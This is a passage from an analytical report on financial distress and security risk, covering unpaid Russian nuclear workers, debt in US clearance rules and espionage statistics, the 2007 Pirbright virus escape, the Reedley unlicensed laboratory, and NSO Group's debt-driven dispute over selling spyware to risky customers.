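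The effect of these programmes on actual defections seems very hard to measure. With only one known attempt by a group, there were almost no defections to reduce, and any secret sales of knowledge would be missing from the data. The effect of funding security is much easier to measure, because an inspector can check whether a guard is at his post and whether the alarm has power before and after someone pays the bill. At the Kurchatov Institute, $2,400 a year would have paid for a guard on the building. New security systems stood idle in 1998 for lack of maintenance money, which suggests that foreign governments were slow to recognise that equipment was not enough.

 

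The aid programmes also gave outsiders access to the sites, which is how a visiting American team saw the unguarded uranium. That access has since shrunk. Digges (2025) reports that Russia has cut itself off from decades of international cooperation on its Cold War nuclear legacy, and that the system for managing it is underfunded and hidden from public scrutiny.

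## Debt as a warning sign in employees with access

Western governments feared that unpaid Russian scientists would sell what they knew. The US government worries about its own employees for the same reason, and checks the debts of anyone seeking access to classified information. The concern is insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by neglect. If debt makes people more likely to betray an employer, a firm that stops paying its staff may raise its own insider risk.

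### How the clearance rules treat money

Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016, has set the rules for US security clearances since June 2017. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, uses it to decide who may have access to classified information and special nuclear material. Guideline F, one of the directive's thirteen guidelines, covers personal finances.

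The guideline gives several reasons for concern. People who do not pay their debts may lack self-control or judgement, or may be unwilling to follow rules. Debt can also be a symptom of problems such as gambling or heavy drinking. The last reason is the only one in which the shortage of money is itself the danger: someone who owes too much may have to do something illegal to raise cash.

Under Guideline F, it counts against applicants if they cannot or will not pay their debts, have a history of missed payments, regularly spend more than they earn, or fail to file or pay their taxes. Fraud, borrowing to gamble, and hiding gambling losses also count against them. Unexplained wealth does too, because it may come from crime, including espionage. The guideline sets no limit on how much a person may owe.

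Applicants can answer concerns about debt by showing that the trouble is long past, or that it came from something largely beyond their control, such as illness, divorce or job loss, and that they acted responsibly. Keeping to a repayment plan also helps, as does receiving counselling that is clearly working.

Suppose two employees each owe $40,000. One fell behind after a medical emergency and is repaying what she can, while the other has the money but refuses to pay. The guideline favours the first employee, although she is the one who needs cash. Because it mainly tests character, it may excuse the people most tempted to sell secrets.

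Officials can also grant a clearance with conditions, such as regular financial statements or extra monitoring. But money trouble alone can decide a case. In September 2025 the Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals ruled against someone in *PSH-25-0101* (2025), where Guideline F, the financial guideline, was the only one cited.

Investigators used to review a cleared employee's finances only once every several years. The government now also runs automated checks of credit reports and other records, so it can find an unpaid account or a bankruptcy much sooner. However, a credit report rarely shows why someone stopped paying, which matters a great deal under the guideline, and it leaves out cash gifts and private loans.

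### How many spies were in debt

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. Herbig wrote it for the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, whose researchers judged each person's motives from published sources, without interviewing the offenders. The last column of the table shows the share of each group with any money motive, calculated from Herbig's counts.

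| When the spying began | People | Money was the only motive | Money was the main motive among several | Money was a motive of any strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–79 | 68 | 29% | 15% | 60% |
| 1980–89 | 74 | 35% | 28% | 78% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 10% | 27% | 55% |

Money was the only or main motive for 44% of the earliest group, 63% of those who began in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. Nearly all of the fall from 63% to 37% was in the share of people motivated only by money.

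Other counts agree closely with Herbig's when they define motive the same way. Heuer's *Financial Irresponsibility* (1993) reported that money motivated at least 67.8% of 115 Americans arrested for espionage between 1945 and 1990. In Herbig's data for 1947 to 1989, money was a motive of some kind for 70%. Taylor and Snow's *Cold War Spies* (2010) reported that money was the primary motive in 55.4% of cases, and Herbig's data show it as the only or main motive for 54%. The three sources must include many of the same spies, so they do not independently confirm one another.

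The fall after 1990 partly reflects what counts as espionage. Herbig's most recent group contains more people who leaked secrets, broke export laws or stole trade secrets, and classic espionage for a foreign government dropped from 95% of cases to 78%. Loyalty to another country or cause also became more common as the only or main motive, rising from 18% to 35%.

In Herbig's data, 47 people began spying mainly for money in the ten years from 1980, but only 25 did in the next 26 years. This decline fits poorly with the argument in *Technological, Social, and Economic Trends That Are Increasing U.S. Vulnerability to Insider Espionage*, a defence report, that more employees had money and gambling problems that could lead them to spy. Some recent spies may still be undetected, but there would have to be many of them to reverse the decline.

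Wanting money is also different from being in debt. According to published sources, 68 of the 209 spies (33%) had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. An immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered the spying in only 16 cases. Money was a motive for 136 of the spies, and at least half of them had no reported debt trouble. Herbig does not break the debt figure down by decade, so it cannot show whether debt became less common among spies as money became a weaker motive.

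The true share of debtors may be higher than 33%, because the sources often lack information about a spy's finances. The figure also has no clear benchmark. Credit counsellors once treated monthly payments on consumer credit above 20% of take-home pay as a sign of serious difficulty, and only about 5% of Americans were over that limit. By that standard, debt was very common among spies. But "trouble with debt" is a looser description, and reporters may have applied it after an arrest, when they were looking for a motive. People with clearances have also passed a financial check, so they may differ from the general population.

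Two men who passed information to the same businessman, Tai Shen Kuo, had financial motives that a check for debt could miss. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, was trying to start a consulting firm, and Kuo was his only client. Between 1997 and 2008, Fondren wrote 30 papers for a Chinese contact of Kuo's, some of them using classified material, for $800 to $1,500 each. He regained a Top Secret clearance in 2001, after he began writing for Kuo. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, had a gambling habit, which Kuo paid for on trips to Las Vegas. Bergersen also hoped that Kuo would give him a lucrative job after he left the government. A credit report would not have shown either benefit.

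### The critical path and the case of Aldrich Ames

Many people have debts and hardly any become spies, so researchers have tried to work out what else has to happen. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), describe a path that begins before the person joins the organisation. Future offenders tend to arrive with predispositions such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, a record of breaking rules, or ties to hostile groups. Stress, which may be personal, professional or financial, then acts on these weaknesses. Debt usually enters the model as a source of financial stress.

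The next step in the model is concerning behaviour that colleagues or managers could notice, such as arguments, security violations or financial misconduct. Money can therefore appear twice, as a strain on the employee and in what the employee does about it. Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780. They list severe financial stress among his stressors and his request to the French for a loan among his concerning behaviours.

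The last step before the hostile act is a poor response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the warning signs, investigate them badly, or dismiss the employee so abruptly that the danger grows. A good response can prevent the act. Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show all the factors.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, fits the path well. His father was severely dependent on alcohol. Police had arrested Ames three times by his early twenties, and he had failed out of college shortly before joining the agency. At the CIA he had financial, marital and professional problems and added to a long record of alcohol-related violations. Shaw and Sellers list his case among those where investigators later concluded that the organisation had missed warnings.

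Ames said he began spying to get $50,000 to pay his debts. A credit check at that point might have identified him as a risk. Once the Soviets had paid him, however, he could clear the debts, and the warning sign became unexplained wealth. Forty-four of the 209 spies in Herbig's study showed such wealth while they were spying. It can help investigators catch spies, but it appears only after the spying has begun.

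Debt also explains only part of what Ames did, because he went on to make more than $1 million. In a later interview he said the money mattered because of what it showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." A psychiatrist interviewed three other spies who had wanted money, including Robert Hanssen of the FBI, and concluded that the underlying motive is usually a fear of failure. Spies' explanations from prison may be self-serving, and four men are a small sample. But if the explanation is right, the size of a debt matters less than what it means to the person who owes it.

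### The Carnegie Mellon model

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's computer security programme, CERT, built a similar model from cases of espionage and computer sabotage. Stephen Band and colleagues published the comparison in 2006, and Herbig summarises it. The researchers found that most spies and saboteurs shared personal predispositions that made them more likely to do harm. Stressful events, including punishment at work, then raised the risk. Concerning behaviour was often visible before and during the crime, and many offenders did things on their computers that could have alerted their employers. In many cases the organisation ignored or failed to detect broken rules, and weak physical and electronic access controls made the crime easier.

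This model includes financial needs in its definition of a predisposition, while Shaw and Sellers treat money as a stressor that comes later. A check at hiring could detect a need for money that is a lasting trait, but an employer has to keep checking to detect one that comes from a sudden loss.

Some of the same people worked on both approaches. Shaw helped write a 2011 Carnegie Mellon model of how insiders steal intellectual property, and Band reviewed Shaw and Sellers's article before publication. The models' resemblance therefore adds little to the evidence for either.

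Both models also start from people who were caught, which is selection on the outcome. Comparing spies with saboteurs shows what they have in common, but finding what sets them apart from harmless colleagues requires studying those colleagues too. Shaw and Sellers cite a finding that 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a poor performance review, a quarrel or a stressful working environment, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Most honest employees would probably also experience at least one such event over a few years.

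The evidence for the order of the steps is also thin. It comes from an unpublished analysis of a Carnegie Mellon database, and Shaw and Sellers list the order of events as a topic for future research. They acknowledge that the ability to predict who will cause harm is "not well established". In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw later extended the model to cover "crime scripts" that accompany insiders' actions, but describing past cases more fully does not show that the model can predict new ones.

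The model's developers have since turned the path into a score. In a pilot study, employees with no known problems averaged 14.8, employees referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and past offenders averaged 51.7. The averages rise in the expected order, but investigators know far more about a convicted spy's drinking, debts and family than about an ordinary colleague's, and some of the gap may reflect that extra information. A stronger test would score employees first and then track which of them caused harm, but it would need a very large number of employees because so few ever do.

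### Does debt predict harm?

The consultancy EASI Consult (2010) reviewed the evidence for Guideline F in a paper that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later released. Although the review covered comparisons between spies and similar people who had not spied, the consultancy found "virtually no direct empirical evidence" about whether the guideline predicts later security behaviour. It relied mostly on research into other workplace misconduct, such as white-collar crime, and concluded that financial problems tend to come before security violations.

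EASI Consult gives two explanations for the link between debt and security violations. Debt creates a motive to sell secrets, and people who get into debt also tend to have traits, such as poor self-control and a taste for risk, that make violations more likely. If these traits explain most of the link, paying off employees' debts would not reduce the risk much.

In the review, between 19% and 34% of people relapsed after bankruptcy counselling, compared with 92% after treatment for compulsive gambling. A vetting officer therefore has more reason to be reassured by counselling for ordinary debt than by treatment for gambling.

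The amount an employee owes seems to be a poor guide to the risk they pose. According to MITRE's *Defining and Measuring Psychological Financial Strain (not Debt)* (2024), many insiders turned to espionage over debts as small as $1,000, while many people who owe $100,000 do no harm. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, proposes asking how people feel about their finances. It ranks employees who have heavy debts and are distressed about money as the highest risk, followed by those who are distressed without heavy debts, ahead of those who owe a lot but are not worried.

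MITRE tested whether anyone could measure employees' financial strain. It had 323 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC, complete a 92-item questionnaire covering eight aspects of strain. A relative, a close friend and a manager then answered the same questions about each employee. Relatives judged three of the eight aspects successfully, managers judged one, and friends judged none. Combining the answers of relatives and managers raised the total to five. The employees' visits to finance-related websites were not significantly related to their strain.

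The study did not examine whether strained employees were more likely to cause harm, so MITRE's ranking remains a hypothesis. The ranking would also be hard to apply. Credit reports are cheap and easy to check automatically, but they measure debt, which MITRE considers a weaker sign than strain. To measure strain, an employer would have to question employees or their families, who would have good reason to hide it if they feared the employee would lose the job.

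A credit alert is a reason to talk to an employee, but weak grounds for suspecting them of espionage. Espionage is so rare that nearly everyone the alert flags will be harmless, just as nearly all distressed firms will have no serious lapse. The alert will also miss many spies, since published sources did not link two-thirds of Herbig's cases to debt trouble.

### When the employer runs out of money

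Money trouble at a firm can put many employees under strain at once. They may lose their jobs, wait months for their wages, or find that shares they were counting on are worthless. The signs of strain MITRE measured included expecting to be unable to meet future needs and having self-esteem that depends on money. In these terms, an employee with savings and no debts could feel severe strain after losing expected wealth, even though a credit check would show no problem.

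A small rise in individual risk could matter more to a firm than to someone deciding whether to trust one employee. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees with access to sensitive designs, and each has a one in 20,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The company should expect a theft about once every ten years. If missed wages triple everyone's risk, each employee's chance is still only three in 20,000, which is no basis for suspicion, but the company should now expect a theft about every three years.

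Nobody has established that missed wages triple the risk. In Russia, interest in working abroad fell during years of late pay and few known defections followed, which is a reason for caution. Guideline F was also written for individuals with unusual problems. A vetting officer who applied it to a company that had stopped paying wages might excuse every employee, because a business downturn is beyond their control. That would be a fair judgement of their characters, but they would still need money.

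The critical path suggests that an employer's finances can increase the risk in two ways. They create stress, and they can also make the organisation respond badly if the firm cuts the managers and security staff who would notice a troubled employee. In a study of attacks on financial companies' computer systems that Shaw and Sellers cite, someone else knew specific details of the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, and in 64% of those cases a co-worker knew. A firm that dismisses half its staff loses some of the colleagues who might learn of such plans, and those who remain may have nobody to report them to.

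Shaw and Sellers also report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage incidents in a study of critical infrastructure. This does not show that layoffs are dangerous, because the figure leaves out dismissed employees who did no damage. Employers also often dismiss people for misconduct, and those people may have been more dangerous to begin with. One of the article's examples is a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him, and did not mention money.

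Theft may happen at a different time from sabotage. An angry former employee can attack a system from outside if an old password still works, but someone who wants to take documents will find it easiest before leaving. A firm that announces layoffs weeks in advance may therefore face most of its theft risk while the affected employees still have access.

In *Security Implications of the Global Financial Crisis*, Burton and Stewart (2009) raised layoffs and household debt as security concerns during the crisis. In January 2009, US employers laid off 237,902 workers in 2,227 mass layoffs. Herbig's data offer only a crude check on whether such a shock produces more spies. Her most recent group spans 26 years, and only 25 people in it spied mainly for money, so even a doubling during the crisis would be hard to see. Her cases also leave out most ordinary theft of company data. To measure how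 layoffs affect such theft, a researcher would need to compare thefts at firms that cut staff with those at similar firms that did not, and count the departing employees who took nothing.

Late wages may create a more lasting problem than layoffs, because unpaid employees keep their access, as Russian nuclear workers did. An outside inspector can check whether the firm pays wages on time, whether former employees' accounts still work, and whether anyone still reads the security alerts, but cannot easily measure how resentful unpaid employees are.

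## Pirbright and Reedley: two biological laboratories short of money

A biological laboratory can lose control of dangerous material even if every employee is loyal, because it also relies on filters, freezers and drains that cost money to maintain. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from Pirbright, a government-licensed site in southern England, after years of argument over who should pay for new drains. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, came across an unlicensed private laboratory that held the stock of a failed test-kit company. Pirbright's public owner, its regulator and its several funders all knew that its buildings were in poor condition, whereas officials had not noticed the Reedley laboratory before then.

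### How the virus got out of Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. An epidemic in 2001 cost Britain about £8 billion. In 2007 Pirbright was the only site in the country allowed to work with the live virus. A public research council, the BBSRC, owned the site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded research centre. The institute sublet part of it to Merial, a multinational that made vaccines.

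On 3 August 2007 tests confirmed foot and mouth disease at a farm a few kilometres away. Laboratories used the strain, and scientists did not believe it was circulating in nature. The outbreak reached eight farms, and officials slaughtered 2,160 animals, according to Anderson's (2008) review for the prime minister, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*.

The virus's most likely escape route was the drains. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, explains that Merial grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres and treated its liquid waste with citric acid, which kills most of the virus but not necessarily all. Merial's site director thought that as much as 10% of the virus in a batch might end up in the waste. Even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of that, the two batches Merial made in July would have sent about a billion infectious units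 into the drains. In earlier experiments, a dose of 12.5 units infected half the cattle that inhaled it.

The waste then ran through buried pipes, some perhaps 50 years old, to a plant on the institute's land that treated it with caustic soda for 24 hours. Because the waste might still be infectious when it entered the pipes, they were officially part of the high-security containment system and should have been watertight. *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. The HSE concluded that virus had probably leaked into the soil and that heavy rain may have made matters worse. Construction lorries then probably carried contaminated soil along a road that passed the first infected farm. They were on the site because the government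 was paying for new laboratories.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. When Spratt reported, nobody had shown that the soil contained live virus, and the pipes had probably been leaking for months or years without causing an outbreak. Genetic tests could not show whether the virus came from Merial or the institute, since the outbreak strain differed from Merial's at five positions and from the institute's at six. The HSE thought live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but also found that the company had met its obligation to treat the waste first, as Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) notes.

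### The argument over the drains

The institute, Merial, the BBSRC and the environment ministry, Defra, had been writing to one another about replacing the pipes since 2003. They could not agree on the cost, the specification or how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for. Plans to rebuild the whole site complicated matters. The institute's biological safety officer spent four years trying to get an agreement on funding. Spratt concluded that "money had not been made available".

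Each party knew something that another needed to know.

| | Role at Pirbright | Position on the drains before the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| BBSRC | Owned the site and gave the institute its core funding | Had banned the release of noxious substances in Merial's lease, and assumed no live virus was entering the pipes |
| Institute for Animal Health | Ran the shared pipes and the final treatment plant | Wanted new pipes, but its safety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus in its waste |
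| Merial | Produced nearly all the virus on the site | Thought live virus was very likely to be in its waste, and had not agreed who should pay for new pipes |
| Defra | Licensed and inspected both laboratories, and bought research from the institute | Knew that live virus was probably entering the pipes, and relied on the final treatment plant to kill it |

Steve Visscher, the BBSRC's chief executive, told the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills that the two laboratories' licences were confidential, so neither the BBSRC nor the institute could count on seeing what Defra had allowed Merial to do (*Minutes of Evidence*, 2008). The institute charged Merial by the cubic metre for treating its waste, regardless of how much live virus the waste contained.

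The institute had been in financial difficulty for some time. In 2002 a review for the BBSRC called parts of its laboratories "shabby". The institute laid off staff in 2005, and in March 2007 its director warned Defra that its buildings prevented it from keeping risks as low as similar European laboratories did. This looks like financial constraint rather than distress, because the institute was still operating but could not get money for the repairs it wanted. Merial had no obvious shortage of money. Its worldwide sales exceeded $2 billion in 2006, and Spratt described its production facilities as state of the art.

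Ministers denied that a lack of money had caused the escape. Hilary Benn, the environment secretary, told the Select Committee on Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (*Minutes of Evidence*, 2007) that the government had already spent £31 million on renewing the site. He said that if the institute had considered the drains urgent, it would have raised them when discussing how to spend that money. Another minister said that the government would clearly have dealt with the drains if it had known about the problems. In its *Sixth Report*, the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills found Spratt's explanation more persuasive.

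The letters support Spratt, since they show that the institute had repeatedly asked for new pipes and that Defra knew it. But Benn's figure suggests that the problem was partly how the funders divided the money. Laboratory managers told the committee that governments will pay for a new building and then forget what it costs to run. A top-security laboratory might occupy 1% of a building's floor space and use 10% of its maintenance and utility budget. The prospect of new laboratories can also make repairs to the old ones look wasteful. Spratt warned against this reasoning because the new laboratories would not be ready until about 2012.

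Lack of money is a poor explanation for the failure to inspect the pipes. Benn admitted that nobody had looked down them. After the outbreak, the HSE commissioned a survey and completed its investigation within four weeks, so finding the damage was quick and presumably not very expensive. A survey might have been unwelcome, though, because somebody would have had to pay for repairs if it proved there was a leak. Spratt also suspected complacency, because nearly 50 years had passed without an infection on a nearby farm.

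A second leak helps to separate the effect of money from the effect of poor communication, because by then the drains had been repaired but the institute's relationship with Merial, its tenant, was as bad as before. Defra made improvements to the drains a condition of letting Merial resume production, and renewed its licence on 6 November 2007. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the drains, but this time the repaired system contained it. The institute told Anderson that it had not known Merial was making vaccine again, although the new licence required the two to agree on how they would share information.

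The layoffs of 2005 might also have created an insider risk. Two former employees alleged breaches of security, and the institute told Defra that their motives were vindictive. One member of staff could not remember the access code to the containment area ever changing, so laid-off employees with a grievance might still have been able to get in, much as Shaw and Sellers would have feared. But Spratt's team found nothing to suggest that anyone had released the virus deliberately.

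### A regulator that was also a customer

Defra was both the institute's regulator and its largest customer. Spratt says Defra funded about 65% of the work at Pirbright, while Anderson's figures for 2007–08 show that it provided £5.0 million of an £11.6 million budget, or 43%. Merial also sold vaccine to Defra. Spratt thought people could see this as a conflict of interest and recommended considering an independent inspector such as the HSE.

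The conflict was real in at least one respect, because Defra would pay more for its own research if its inspectors demanded better maintenance. By 2008 the institute was charging customers the full cost of their research, including laboratory upkeep. Defra had received no extra money to cover this and could afford fewer projects as a result. Some of the cost of better maintenance at Pirbright would therefore have fallen on the regulator's own ministry, whereas the NRC was accused of giving weight to the costs of the owner at Davis-Besse.

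It is uncertain whether the conflict of interest affected any decision. Anderson interviewed the official who regulated the site, an experienced vet, and judged that he was doing his best with limited resources. The official knew that live virus was probably entering the drains but trusted the final treatment plant to deal with it. Nobody at Defra formally assessed the danger or referred it to more senior staff, and Anderson reports that the ministry accepted it as a "tacit risk". An overstretched inspector with no conflict of interest might have made the same mistake. But the Sixth Report quotes the view of Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations after the outbreak, that an independent regulator would have acted on Merial's letters about the state of the drains.

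The inspections were also weak. Defra usually visited once a year, but its inspectors did not test any of the equipment. At Merial, Defra shared the work with a separate agency that licensed veterinary medicines, and the two did not exchange reports. The maximum fine for breaking the terms of a licence was £5,000.

Farmers also could not easily make the laboratories pay for the wider damage. Mr Justice Tugendhat dismissed the claims of seven of the claimants in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009). According to Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), the judgment limited liability for losses from the government's response to such an outbreak. Restrictions on moving and exporting animals had affected farms across the country. Shavell's model predicts that a firm will take too little care when it is too poor to pay for the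 harm it causes, but a rich firm has the same incentive if the law does not make it pay.

### The warehouse in Reedley

Universal Meditech sold pregnancy and Covid-19 tests from Fresno, California. After it failed, a linked company, Prestige Biotech, moved its stock and biological material to a warehouse in Reedley, a small city nearby. Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose attached to the building, which was supposed to be empty. Inside she found workers, test kits, laboratory mice and refrigerated samples, some labelled with the names of pathogens. Her job was to enforce rules on buildings and land use, and no system for monitoring laboratories had led her there.

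Federal law left a large gap in the oversight of private laboratories. Anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of "select agents", such as Ebola virus, must register and accept inspections, but many microbes that can make people seriously ill are not on the list. Private laboratories need no general federal licence, and the safety conditions attached to federal research grants do not bind a company that receives none. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention visited the warehouse but did not test the samples, a decision that a select committee of the House of Representatives criticised in 2023. Without tests, officials had to rely on the labels, which are weak evidence of what a container holds, particularly when its owner is suspected of fraud.

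Money trouble helps to explain why the material was in Reedley. A company that was still operating would have had less reason to move everything to a warehouse, and one with cash could have paid a specialist to destroy what it no longer needed. Money is a weaker explanation for the secrecy. In October 2023 federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, whom they linked to both companies, with distributing misbranded medical devices and making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration. They alleged that from December 2020, well before the discovery in Reedley, the companies had sold Covid-19 tests without the required authorisation.

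If that is true, Universal Meditech began evading oversight while it was still trading, so its later failure cannot have caused the evasion. The same willingness to ignore rules might explain both the unauthorised tests and the unlicensed laboratory. Financial pressure could still have contributed, because a firm can be desperate for sales long before it closes. To find out, an investigator would need the company's accounts for 2020 and a record of how it stored its samples in Fresno. If it stored them as badly there as in Reedley, insolvency would explain little beyond the move.

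An outsider would have had difficulty using Universal Meditech's financial distress as a warning. It was a small private company, and its failure would have meant little to anyone who did not know that it kept biological material. Defra, by contrast, knew what Pirbright's laboratories held and how short of money the institute was.

### Dangerous material after its owner fails

When a company enters liquidation under US bankruptcy law, a court-supervised trustee takes control of its property, sells what has value and distributes the proceeds to creditors. Dangerous material often costs more to dispose of than anyone would pay for it. The law generally allows a trustee to abandon property that is a burden on the estate. Abandoned property usually goes back to the bankrupt company, which by then may have no staff or money.

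The US Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil company, had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals. When the trustee abandoned the company's New York site, the guards left and the fire-suppression system went out of use. The Court ruled that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards.

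The ruling is less helpful for a freezer full of samples. Somebody must first identify the hazard, and that may be impossible if the scientists have left and the labels are unreliable. Forbidding a trustee to abandon the freezer also does not provide the money to keep it running. The estate may have almost nothing left, and creditors will object to spending the remainder on disposal. Delay is especially problematic with biological material because, if the electricity is cut off for non-payment, the samples can thaw before a court decides who is responsible for them.

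A company can also fail without a trustee taking charge. Its owners may stop paying the rent and leave the landlord with the contents, or a creditor may remove the assets. A representative of Prestige told officials that Prestige was a creditor of Universal Meditech and had taken over its assets. Such a creditor wants its money back, so it has a reason to keep whatever might sell and to avoid paying for disposal. Lenders may keep a struggling firm from making reckless investments, but that doesn't mean they know how to store microbes.

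In Reedley, local officials eventually obtained warrants and destroyed the material in 2023. If Merial had failed, the situation would have been much easier to handle. Defra knew which virus the company held and could suspend its licence, and Spratt's team found that the stocks matched the records. The site also had a public owner. Even so, the parties argued over the drains for four years, so they might also have disagreed about who should pay for the clean-up.

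A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring the money in advance, as with nuclear decommissioning funds and Texas drillers' insurance. A laboratory could post a bond large enough to pay for a few months of electricity and security and for the destruction of its stocks, and file an up-to-date inventory that a stranger could follow. The bond would have to be out of reach of the laboratory's other creditors. It would also work only for laboratories that the regulator knew about, so a rule would first have to require companies like Universal Meditech to register.

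## NSO Group: a spyware maker in debt and its rules on risky customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells governments a phone-hacking system called Pegasus. The virus at Pirbright escaped by accident, but spyware can do harm when its maker deliberately sells it to the wrong customer, so the main safeguard is the choice of customers. In late 2021 NSO nearly ran out of money for wages, and its chief executive proposed selling again to customers that the company's own reviewers considered risky. Outsiders seldom learn how a private company makes such decisions, but court papers and press reports show who argued for these sales and who refused.

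### What Pegasus does and who approves a sale

Pegasus lets its operator read a phone's messages, look through its photos, track its location and switch on its camera, according to TRT World's *US adds Israeli spyware company NSO Group to trade blacklist*. Some versions infect a phone without the owner tapping anything. Each licence limits how many phones a customer can infect in a given period. NSO Group says in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) that customers run the system themselves and that it cannot see whom they target. The company can investigate a complaint and cut a customer off, but by then the customer may already have spied on someone.

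Israel regulates Pegasus as a defence product. NSO needs a marketing licence from the defence ministry's export control agency before it can discuss a sale, and an export licence to complete one. The agency does its own assessment of the human rights risk and requires the buying government to sign a declaration on how it will use the product. But the Israeli government also has an interest in NSO's success. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a Haaretz report that the prime minister's office had approached Washington on the company's behalf. Defra had a similar conflict of interest at Pirbright, where it was both regulator and customer.

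NSO adopted its own review procedure in April 2020. According to The Jerusalem Post, staff gave each potential customer a weighted score based on public information and on indexes of human rights and free expression in its country, then added the risk of the product it wanted. The company's general counsel made the final risk classification. Managers could approve ordinary sales. NSO's rules also allowed elevated-risk sales if a governance committee approved them, and the committee could veto them or attach conditions.

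The committee was not very independent. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) lists its five members: the chief executive, the general counsel, the executive chairman, a founding partner of the private equity firm that owned most of NSO, and a senior adviser to that firm, who chaired the committee and counted as its independent member. Decisions needed only a simple majority. By the end of 2023 the independent member was Yuval Karniel, a media law specialist who had been a paid adviser to NSO in 2021.

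In the 2021 report, NSO said it had ruled out more than 55 countries and rejected over $300 million in possible sales on human rights grounds. It also said it had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016. These claims are hard to check because NSO does not name its customers, and some of the rejected sales might have fallen through anyway. NSO also said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus. That figure is not very reassuring, since most people whose phones Pegasus infects never find out and so cannot allege misuse. Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* compared NSO's report to a sales brochure.

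### A buyout at the peak

NSO was doing well when it took on debt. Its revenue in 2018 was an estimated $250 million, according to *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO* (Cheslow, 2022). In 2019 its founders and Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, bought out its previous majority owner in a deal that valued NSO at about $1 billion. Novalpina took 70% of the company and borrowed much of the purchase price. Published figures for the debt range from $400 million to $500 million.

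Globes' *Squabbling threatens NSO sale* reports an estimate that the interest came to $65 million a year, or about a quarter of NSO's 2018 revenue. A Luxembourg holding company owed the money, and NSO had not guaranteed the debt, but the holding company needed NSO's profits to pay the lenders.

In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation into governments' use of NSO's spyware against journalists, dissidents and activists. NSO then went several months without a new sale, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 9to5Mac's *iPhone spyware maker NSO struggled to make payroll*. It was also spending heavily on drone monitoring and data analysis, which its executives hoped would attract a buyer. By December it had used up most of its cash, according to a Bloomberg report that The Star carried as *NSO Group burned up most of its cash*.

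On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it with US technology. According to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), the department applied a "presumption of denial" to those licences, meaning it would refuse them by default. Days later the rating agency Moody's downgraded the group's debt to Caa2, a grade for borrowers at very high risk of default, and warned that new customers would be hard to find.

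NSO was so short of money that it might have missed its November payroll without a loan. The loan was probably the $10 million it borrowed from Berkeley Research Group (BRG), although BRG's lawyer later told a court that BRG had lent the money on condition that it went to NSO's drone subsidiary, Convexum.

### The argument over elevated-risk customers

Novalpina's three partners had fallen out, and the investors in its fund, including pension funds from Oregon and Alaska, replaced them with BRG, an American consultancy. BRG therefore represented the majority owners, and its job was to wind up the fund and recover what it could.

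At a meeting in New York that autumn, NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, asked BRG's managers why the company should not resume selling to risky clients. When they refused, he suggested moving Pegasus's code and engineers to a company with a different name, which the US blacklist would not cover. He indicated that a large American defence contractor might own the new company. The move would have directly evaded oversight, because its purpose was to put the same product out of a regulator's reach.

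The argument continued in letters between lawyers, which became public through a Tel Aviv court dispute over Convexum's future. The creditors, who included Credit Suisse and two American hedge funds, wanted the sales to go ahead. Their lawyers wrote in December that they understood the need for caution, but that BRG's "blunt-instrument approach" had worsened the cash shortage and prevented NSO from accepting any new customers.

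BRG's lawyers replied that the creditors were demanding approval for sales to elevated-risk customers "without a thorough governance review", according to Gizmodo's *Here's Why the World's Most Infamous Spyware Maker Is Broke*. They said that all potential new orders for Pegasus since the Pegasus Project had come from such customers. BRG also argued that NSO had to fix the problems that had led to its blacklisting. A member of BRG's legal team told Cheslow that nobody would object to sales to democracies.

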